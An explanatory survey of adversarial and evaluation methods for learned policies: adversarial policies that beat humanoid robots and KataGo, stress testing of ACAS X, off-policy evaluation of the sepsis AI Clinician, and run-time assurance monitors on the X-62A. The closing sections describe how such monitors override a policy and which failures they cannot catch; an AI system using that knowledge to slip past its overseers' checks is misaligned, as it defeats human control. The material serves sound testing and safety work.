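Moving the coin in CoinRun exposed a weakness, but the researchers had to guess where to look. An enemy would search for the change that does the most harm. Researchers can imitate this search by training an adversarial policy, an agent rewarded only when one fixed opponent, called the victim, fails.

They first freeze the victim. In a two-player game the next state depends on both players' actions, but the frozen victim's action follows from a fixed rule, so it becomes part of the environment:

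next state = T(s, a, π_v(s))

Here T is the simulator's rule for moving from one state to the next, a is the adversary's action and π_v is the victim's policy. The adversary now faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on. After training, the researchers test the adversary against other opponents. If it beats the victim but loses to them, it has found a weakness peculiar to the victim, but if it beats them too, it may just be a stronger player.

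The quantity at stake is the victim's exploitability:

exploitability = best possible opponent's average result against the victim − average result for the same side when both players play perfectly

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large game. A trained adversary gives a lower bound, because a better adversary may exist.

### Simulated humanoids

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked policies that another team had trained by self-play for contests between simulated robots. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47 per cent of the time. An adversarial blocker, trained for less than 3 per cent as many steps as the runner, won 86 per cent of the time. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

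To find out why this worked, the team hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner lost to the ordinary blocker more often than before, but it beat the adversary 99 per cent of the time. So the adversary's success depended on the runner seeing its position. Unusual behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of their contests.

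The attack was less effective in sumo wrestling, where an adversary that fell over lost at once. The adversary learned to kneel, and beat one victim 88 per cent of the time this way, but it did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. The attack was weaker still between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, because the four-legged victim observes only 15 of its opponent's joint positions, instead of 24. A dogfighting policy also observes few numbers about its opponent, so it may be harder to confuse in this way. But four-legged robots are also steadier than two-legged ones, which could partly explain why the attack was weaker against them.

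Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent. The team then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and the new adversary won at least as often as the first had. It won by lying down and tripping the runner, so the defence had at least forced the attacker to make contact.

### The attack on KataGo

The humanoids were clumsy by human standards, and a more capable policy might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and searches ahead before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

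The researchers' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. A hand-written restriction on passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then attacked the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring.

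This cyclic attack won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where the program is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often this estimate did not fall until one move before it lost the ring.

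Amateurs can beat this adversary, so it is not a strong Go player. Finding it still took a lot of computing, about 14 per cent as much as KataGo's own training.

### Attempts to defend it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits of search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

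Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was training on more of these positions, which later KataGo networks had done. The second put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and the victim trained against it. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's original design caused the weakness. The table gives the results of new attacks on each.

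| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91 |
| Example positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65 |
| Example positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Cyclic | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds, final attacker | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78 |

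In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because Go forbids repeating an earlier board position.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, even after further training. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) gives this idea some support. In other two-player games, it found that retraining a victim against adversaries from one method also made it more resistant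 to adversaries from other methods.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares six defences, each tested against 432 learned attackers that differed in their training settings. The strongest 5 per cent of attackers against one defence were mostly different from the strongest against another. A developer who tries one standard attacker and sees no failures may therefore have missed failures that an attacker trained with other settings would find.

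In the summer of 2026, Go programs still showed a large gap between their ordinary strength and their worst case. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July, with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* puts that head start at about 18 points and quotes Shin as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". A month later, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best programs by playing chaotic, apparently stupid moves, even after giving the program nine stones. Ke made the claim on a livestream and did not demonstrate it, but one of Wang's co-authors had already won a game with that handicap.

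### Why a strong policy can have a glaring weakness

Self-play weights each position by how often the policy and its copies reach it. If a ring appears in one self-play game in 100,000 and the program loses every such game, its win rate falls by only 0.001 percentage points, so there is almost no training signal to correct the error. An opponent that can create a ring in every game would win every time.

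An idealised form of self-play converges in theory on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice, if neither copy of the network builds rings, neither learns to attack or defend them. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer attributes the cyclic weakness to a lack of data, because rings are rare in self-play and vary greatly in size, shape and surroundings. An adversary that finds one exploitable variant is not rewarded for finding others, so many remain after a patch. The gift attack has a similar cause, since the rule against repetition almost never affects the best move. The network's predictions in the gift positions stay the same when the developer changes the rule.

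Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely cause of these failures, though they have not ruled out a more general problem with deep learning. The vision transformer's failure fits the self-play explanation, because the transformer shared KataGo's style of training but not its network design.

Training against a varied population may help. Heron's agent Falco trained against a league of 102 opponents, which gave it far more variety than a single copy of itself would have. But Heron kept the agents with the highest win rates. An agent that could beat only Falco would have ranked poorly, so the selection may have removed the opponents that would have exposed a blind spot in Falco.

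### What an enemy would need

The main objection to these experiments is that the attackers had unusual access. Gleave's adversary could play the victim as often as needed, and Wang's could also query KataGo's network for its choice of move in any position. An air force cannot fly millions of practice fights against an enemy's aircraft, so it would need to capture or steal a copy of the policy, or build a good imitation.

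Attacks developed on one program can also work on another, which answers part of this objection. Wang and colleagues' adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, though surprising for a player that amateurs can beat. The Go expert on the team then studied the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, used the cyclic attack to win more than 90 per cent of games against a KataGo bot that the team did not run. Other people have since used the attack to beat several more programs.

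So people can understand an attack, adapt it and pass it on. But researchers with extensive access had to find the Go attack first, and the Go programs had all learned in similar ways. A secret policy trained in a secret simulator would be harder to attack.

A deployed policy would still be fixed, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it to avoid introducing new faults, as Gleave and colleagues note. An enemy could study recordings of real fights and try something different each time, much as Banger tried to lure Falco into the ground in his fifth fight. If every aircraft carried the same policy, a trick that worked once would probably work against the whole fleet until the policy was retrained. Falco's high win rate is little reassurance against such an enemy, because published accounts of the trials describe no opponent trained against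 a frozen copy of Falco.

Testing a policy that has to cooperate, such as a wingman, requires a different reward for the adversary, because an adversary rewarded for the team's failure can succeed by not doing its share. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), adversaries with that reward did this in a coin-collecting game, and every victim scored zero. A modified search that avoids such sabotage found a real weakness in one victim, which relied on the two agents always moving around each other clockwise. A wingman with a similar habit could fly well with its training partners but get in the way of a human.

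### Finding rare failures before an enemy does

Developers can use a similar search on their own policies. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for starting conditions that made a simulated car hit a wall or a simulated humanoid fall over. They trained a second network to predict the chance of failure from each start. The finished humanoid policy fell about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely for the network to learn from its falls, so they used records from earlier in training, when the policy was worse. The search draws many starts, runs the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the policy fails.

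| Median result | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Attempts to first failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in attempts | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search, including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

(The reductions are medians over five policies, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the rows above.)

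A search that concentrates on dangerous starts finds far more failures than normal operation would produce. To recover the true rate, Uesato and colleagues weight each result:

estimated failure rate = average of [failure (1 or 0) × p(x)/q(x)]

Here p(x) is how often start x normally occurs and q(x) is how often the search chooses it. If the search tries a start 50 times as often as normal, a failure there counts as one fiftieth of a failure. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, this method needed 750 attempts for the car and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 for random testing.

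The method assumes that the finished policy fails in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. That held for the car and the humanoid but may not hold in Go, where Wang and colleagues' attack on the final KataGo network did not transfer well to a much earlier version. A predictor trained on early failures might therefore have missed the ring. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, which searches directly for varied settings in which a multi-agent policy fails, without needing to train an attacker.

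Adaptive stress testing adds a preference for failures that are likely to happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. The system under test was not a reinforcement-learning policy, but the program looking for its failures used reinforcement learning. That program controlled the random part of the simulation, mainly how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. Its reward had three parts:

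- at each step, log p, where p is the probability of the disturbance it chose
- at the end, a bonus if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically
- at the end, if they did not, a penalty equal to their closest distance

The distance penalty shrinks as the aircraft get closer to each other, which guides the program toward near-collisions. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among paths that end in a near-collision, the most likely one scores highest. Without the probability term, the program could return a path in which a pilot swerves into another aircraft at the last second, which no warning system can prevent. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the program can work without access to the simulator's internal state by choosing the seeds for the simulator's random-number generators.

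Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The encounters began in positions chosen to be dangerous, so these figures are not accident rates. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found no near-collisions.

Several failures involved three aircraft. Each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three were told to fly at the same climb rate, so they closed in without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Many of the other failures occurred only when pilots flew in very unlikely ways, such as first manoeuvring hard against the instruction.

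The team also searched for encounters in which only one of the two systems avoided a near-collision. In 27,000 simulated paths for each search, it found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that the older system, TCAS, avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. A developer could compare two versions of a combat policy in the same way to find what an update had made worse. But the search covers only what the simulator can vary. In these tests the sensors had no noise and every pilot obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not find a near-collision caused by a faulty reading or by a pilot who ignored the warning.

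## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Medical researchers cannot try an untested policy on critically ill patients, so they often train it on hospital records and must also evaluate it from records. Testers of a dogfighting or Go policy can instead run it thousands of times and count its failures. The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

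Doctors have traditionally treated sepsis by aiming for a mean arterial blood pressure above 65 mmHg, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains. They give intravenous fluids until these stop helping, then turn to vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, if the patient is still in shock. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

### The AI Clinician

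In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used records from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted these snapshots into 750 groups by similarity, and each group became one state. Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, and the lowest level of each was "none". The reward depended only on survival, with 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not.

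The program counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each combination of doses. It used these frequencies as a simulator and worked out which doses gave the highest expected return. It left out combinations that doctors had given fewer than five times in a state.

The team then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other intensive-care units, using survival in hospital as the outcome. On a scale from −100 to 100, the policy had an estimated value of 84.5 and the doctors' treatment 56.9. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given, and would have kept patients on vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent. This broke with professional convention, as the dogfight agents' head-on attack had. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the policy recommended.

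Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the AI system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98 per cent of the time. Hospital records can't show this directly, because they contain only the outcome of the treatment each patient received.

### Off-policy evaluation

The figure of 84.5 comes from off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a policy would perform from records of someone else's decisions. The usual method is importance weighting. It gives each patient a weight that depends on how closely the doctors' decisions matched the new policy:

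weight = product over all decisions of [probability that the new policy gives this dose / probability that doctors give it]

estimated value = sum of (weight × return) / sum of weights

The same kind of correction lets testers recover the true failure rate from a search that favours dangerous starting conditions. Those testers could run more simulations when they had too few results, but the hospital records are fixed.

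Suppose 1,000 patients each had two treatment decisions, and the new policy always recommends one particular dose. Doctors gave 990 of them a different dose at least once, so those patients have a weight of zero. The other ten received the recommended dose both times. Nine were in common states, where doctors give that dose half the time. The tenth began in a state where doctors give it only 2 per cent of the time.

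| Patients | Chance that doctors give both recommended doses | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine common matches | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 4 | 36 |
| One rare match | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose six of the nine survived. If the tenth patient also survived, the policy's estimated survival rate is (24 + 100)/136, or 91 per cent. If the tenth died, it is 24/136, or 18 per cent. The weighting is justified because the tenth patient stands in for many similar patients whom doctors treated differently. But with only one such patient, the policy could look excellent or lethal by chance.

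Longer stays make the problem worse. If doctors give the recommended dose half the time, only one in 8,192 stays with 13 decisions will match the policy throughout.

Komorowski and colleagues reduced the problem by evaluating a slightly softened policy, which gives the recommended dose 99 per cent of the time and splits the other 1 per cent among the remaining 24 dose combinations. No patient then has a weight of exactly zero. But if a doctor gave a different dose, which doctors choose 40 per cent of the time in that state, that disagreement alone multiplies the patient's weight by about 0.001.

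### How few patients the estimates rest on

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured the effect on a closely related sepsis policy. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had any weight in the evaluation. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched only 167 patients.

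Komorowski and two of his co-authors on the AI Clinician paper also co-wrote that analysis. All three were co-authors of Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues' *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), which concludes that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice rather than discovering new treatments.

The few patients who match a policy can also be unusually healthy. In the 2018 analysis, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat all the others under one standard method, because only patients who needed neither could match it. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out the same pattern in the AI Clinician's published results, where giving no drugs usually outscored the doctors. They argued that the method largely leaves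 hard cases out of a learned policy's score. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that the no-drug score came from the healthiest patients. They denied that this bias explained their own policy's score, because their policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This is a good reply to the suspicion that the AI Clinician had simply learned to withhold treatment. The estimate is still unreliable, though, because the method gives almost no weight to patients whose doctors disagreed with the policy, whatever the policy recommends.

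The policy's published score of 84.5 also looks too high. The discount factor was 0.99, so survival at the end of a full record of 18 steps is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3 points. Hospital mortality in the test records was 16.4 per cent, so the doctors should score about (0.836 − 0.164) × 84.3 = 56.6, which is close to the reported 56.9. By the same arithmetic, the policy's score is roughly what it would get if every patient survived, which no choice of fluids and vasopressors could plausibly achieve.

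The finding that mortality was lowest where doctors matched the policy is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of chart for their own policy, for one that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. In all three, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses were closest to the recommended ones. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will produce this pattern.

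### Rare doses and arbitrary groups

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for states in which it recommended far more treatment than doctors gave. In one such state, most measurements were close to normal. Doctors most often gave very little fluid and no vasopressor, and 148 of the 161 patients treated this way survived. The policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor. Only six patients had received this combination, and all six survived.

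The program recommended the rare treatment because all six patients who received it survived, compared with 92 per cent for the other treatment. But if the true survival rate were 92 per cent for both, all six would still survive about 60 per cent of the time. One patient in this state was a woman recovering well from heart surgery, whose doctors were gently removing fluid. Ji and colleagues think the policy's recommendation would have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs.

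They then examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely given the recommended treatment, which made up about a quarter of the training data. Doctors usually gave no vasopressors in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended them in 87. So at least some of the policy's departures from usual practice probably result from small samples rather than better medicine.

Komorowski and colleagues argued in their 2019 reply that the system avoids rare decisions. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had given the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time. In the other 237, they had given it 5 per cent of the time or less, and because the minimum was only five cases, the system could recommend treatments with almost no evidence behind them.

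Scarce data can also lead a policy to recommend too little treatment. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried, as potentially better.

The recommendations also depend on how the program groups patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 groups five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The policies learned from the later groupings matched the first on an average of 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 groups, the match with the original policy fell to 14 per cent. Random choices among 25 treatments would match 4 per cent of the time, so the policies were more alike than chance would produce, but a patient's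 recommended dose would usually depend on an arbitrary setting.

The AI Clinician was chosen from 500 models, built from different groupings, because it had the best worst-case estimate. When that policy was held fixed and the grouping used to describe the doctors' behaviour was varied, the policy's lower confidence limit exceeded the doctors' upper limit in only 66.4 per cent of cases.

According to Jeter and colleagues, four-hour steps cause a further problem. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The average for that step may look normal, so the program could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is coarse and called it an initial compromise.

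Ji and colleagues found a probable symptom of this. In the records, the patient was still on a vasopressor in the last step of 4.9 per cent of the stays that ended with discharge and survival. When the learned model simulated the policy's treatments, the figure was 52.8 per cent. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before they leave intensive care. The model also ended many stays far too early, partly because the training data treated the end of the recording window as a discharge. Komorowski and colleagues had defended the model by showing that it reproduced the average length of a record almost exactly, but the average hid these early endings.

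Jeter and colleagues' own reconstruction is less persuasive. It withheld treatment from one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. But it used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so the original authors could fairly reply that it was a different model. The original authors also objected to drawing conclusions from a single patient.

Jeter and colleagues wanted the reward to include short-term goals such as blood pressure. The reward's designers replied that survival is what matters to patients, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements have sometimes made long-term survival worse. This is a reasonable defence, but rewarding only the final outcome gives little information about which of up to 20 decisions helped.

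### Untested at the bedside

No published trial has assigned sepsis patients to receive the learned doses that break with convention and compared their survival with that of patients given ordinary care, so it is not known whether those doses are better or worse. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. They cited a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressors brought shock under control more often. That trial gives some support to the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, but it did not test the individual doses.

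Later studies were designed to evaluate the system in working hospitals. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a "passive evaluation" in which off-duty doctors assessed the system's advice. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a second study, in which senior doctors would evaluate the system in real time at the bedside. AI Analytics' copy of the same registry entry, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, lists the study as observational, with 64 participants and a planned finish in June 2023. The entry was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. Even if completed, a study of this size and design could not have shown an effect on survival.

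The evidence for newer policies is also retrospective. Researchers used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports lower hospital mortality among patients whose care matched the learned rule, but this is an association in past records. CHEST Physician notes that no randomised trial has identified the best way to start vasopressin. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to steroids, also using past records, in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. A June 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, still finds a lack of prospective studies that show outcomes.

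Estimates from records still depend heavily on the estimation method. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared two estimators on 500 sepsis stays, using an organ-failure score in which lower is better. The first produced scores of 66.3 for always giving fluids and 67.2 for never giving them, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The second produced 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that did not overlap. A researcher could therefore report either a clear benefit from fluids or no detectable difference.

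A policy with good scores can also give dangerous advice. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, compared two policies by raising lactate in patients' records and leaving the other measurements unchanged. Higher lactate is a sign of worsening shock and should normally prompt more treatment. The policy with the better standard scores cut treatment by about 15 per cent at moderate to high lactate levels, while the other increased it by about 10 per cent.

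Ren and Liao think the first policy had copied end-of-life care, in which doctors withdraw drugs from dying patients to keep them comfortable. This is plausible, but Ren and Liao could not confirm it because the records do not label such decisions. The AI Clinician study had excluded patients who died soon after doctors stopped their vasopressors, to avoid this problem.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a model with doctors. For each four-hour step, the model recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death in hospital. It is not strictly a reinforcement-learning policy but, like such policies for sepsis, it chooses among combinations of fluids and vasopressors. Importance weighting on 6,928 patients favoured the model over the doctors overall, but the advantage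 disappeared among patients with several abnormal organ systems and among those whose reasonable treatment options varied widely.

The team then gave 228 American critical-care physicians written descriptions of complex cases. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time. Those who saw the model's single recommendation did so 56.3 per cent of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have given 31.8 per cent. When the advice was poor, physicians often reached an optimal treatment by choosing a dose close to the recommended one. A panel of five sepsis experts had decided which treatments were optimal, so an unconventional dose that was better could have counted as a mistake.

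## Flights of learned policies on real aircraft

Learned policies for air combat have been flying a real fighter since December 2022, with pilots on board who can take over, whereas researchers have judged the sepsis policies mainly from records. The flights can show whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in the simulator, which the AlphaDogfight Trials could not show. Most of the results are secret or come from official announcements. Researchers who fly small drones publish far more detail, including what went wrong.

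### December 2022: real aircraft, simulated opponents

The aircraft was the X-62A, also called VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to test autonomous software. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew their agents on it for the Air Combat Evolution programme, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA had planned to try smaller aircraft first but skipped that step, which it says saved a year or more.

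The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the X-62A made 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, shared between Air Combat Evolution and a second programme on longer-range combat. Both programmes used simulated opponents, and DARPA's agents also fired simulated weapons. As in 2020, an agent that flew too close to its opponent therefore could not collide with it. But the agent now had to control a real aircraft and keep it inside real airspace boundaries.

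Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said was to be expected. DARPA's announcement does not describe the differences, which could be as minor as a slightly wider turn or as important as a different choice of tactics. The engineers updated agents with data from a flight and flew the new versions within hours.

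### September 2023: dogfights with a crewed F-16

For two weeks in September 2023, learned agents flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Defense News reports that the agents flew defensively at first, then attacked, and finally made nose-to-nose passes, and that they began some fights at a disadvantage. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between agents, but they never had to take over. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the programme made 21 test flights and that the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

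That speed is probably the aircraft's closing speed. If so, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting at their closest point. But 2,000 feet is still four times the 500-foot minimum in the Air Force's training rules, whereas Falco sometimes passed within 100 feet in 2020. A DARPA video states that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024).

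(Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 flights before the dogfights and gives the speed as Mach 2. The other accounts agree with Kohler.)

These flights are the best evidence for the optimistic view that the agents in the 2020 contest flew dangerously only because nobody had given them the rules. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the early simulations also had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, and that the team added one before the live flights.

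An official update that DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes lists what the team trained and tested for:

- staying within the aircraft's flight limits
- avoiding the ground and other aircraft
- obeying combat training rules
- respecting weapons engagement zones and keeping a clear line of fire

According to the update, the team did this "in advance of formal verification methods", so the evidence that the agents comply comes from tests rather than a mathematical proof.

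The safety record fits the optimistic reading, but it does not show how much the rules reduced performance. A 500-foot safety bubble would have made a simulated head-on gun attack nearly worthless, so an agent that obeys the rules needs other ways to win. A very timid agent would also have had a clean safety record. The win count would help to settle this, but officials withheld it for national security reasons. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He was describing a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and did not specify whether he meant these flights or simulations.

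It is also unclear how severely the flights tested the agents' restraint. The human pilot was presumably following the same training rules, which an enemy would not do, so an agent may never have had to choose between breaking a rule and losing. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights and flew several different agents. The clean record therefore covers a changing set of programs rather than a single policy.

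In 2024, Kendall was confident enough to fly in the X-62A while Shield AI's software flew it in a simulated dogfight against a crewed F-16, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026).

### How run-time assurance works

James Valpiani, who then commanded the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The X-62A could still fly such agents because its pilots could disengage them independently and the aircraft has what the Air Force Research Laboratory calls a safety trip system. A laboratory official said this system let engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours without raising airworthiness problems.

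The general method is run-time assurance, in which a separate, simpler system monitors a policy in operation and overrides it at set limits. F-16s already have a similar system for human pilots, a collision-avoidance program that takes control and steers the aircraft away if the pilot is about to hit the ground and doesn't react. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the program has saved a number of lives.

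A typical system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. It reads the aircraft's position, speed and orientation.
2. It receives the policy's command, such as a rate of roll and a rate of pitch.
3. It calculates whether the aircraft could still stay within every limit after carrying out that command.
4. If so, it passes the command on unchanged.
5. If not, it substitutes the closest safe command, switches to a prepared escape manoeuvre, or returns control to the pilot.

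One way to do the third step is with a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the aircraft is inside a limit and zero at the limit itself. The system allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the designers choose. Suppose the limit is a minimum altitude, h is the height above it in feet, and α is 0.1 per second. At 1,000 feet above the minimum, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 500 feet it may descend at only 50, and at the minimum it may not descend at all. The policy has complete freedom at high altitude and gradually loses it lower down.

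A real aircraft cannot change its rate of descent instantly. If it is descending at 300 feet per second and can accelerate upwards at 4 g, it loses about 350 more feet before it levels off. An override that waits until the aircraft reaches the limit therefore acts too late, so the calculation has to include what the aircraft can physically do.

The X-62A has flown with a system of this kind, called Guardrails. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a human pilot flew it through 14 test points in September 2024, deliberately trying to break the limits in some of them, and that the system passed them all. But a human pilot may not produce the same commands as a learned policy, which can change its commands 50 times a second. An earlier simulation, in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), did use a controller trained by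 reinforcement learning. That controller only kept a model of the X-62A flying straight and level towards another aircraft, and the safety system had to make it turn away. Neither test tried the safety system with a learned policy in a dogfight.

In April 2026, the Test Pilot School tested further safety rules in a project called HAVE HOLIDAYS. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the rules stop an agent from exceeding operational limits that the user sets. The project also put a third-party developer's agent on the aircraft.

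### What an override cannot catch

A run-time system enforces only the limits its designers have written down. It could have kept Falco 500 feet from its opponents, but it would not have stopped Falco from taking a 51 per cent chance of a kill. Nor would it stop a policy from attacking the wrong aircraft or abandoning its partner while flying within those limits. Designers can add a limit for a failure they have thought of, provided they can express it in quantities the aircraft measures, which is easy for altitude but much harder for a rule about which aircraft is hostile.

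The system also depends on accurate inputs and an accurate model of the aircraft. If the sensors place another aircraft 1,000 feet from its true position, the system will keep clear of the wrong area. A mathematical guarantee applies only to the equations the designers used, so it may not hold if the aircraft is damaged or carries an unusual load.

Two limits can conflict. If an aircraft is just above its minimum altitude and another dives on it, there may be no command that satisfies both limits. The designers then have to decide which limit the system may break, or make the system act early enough to prevent the conflict.

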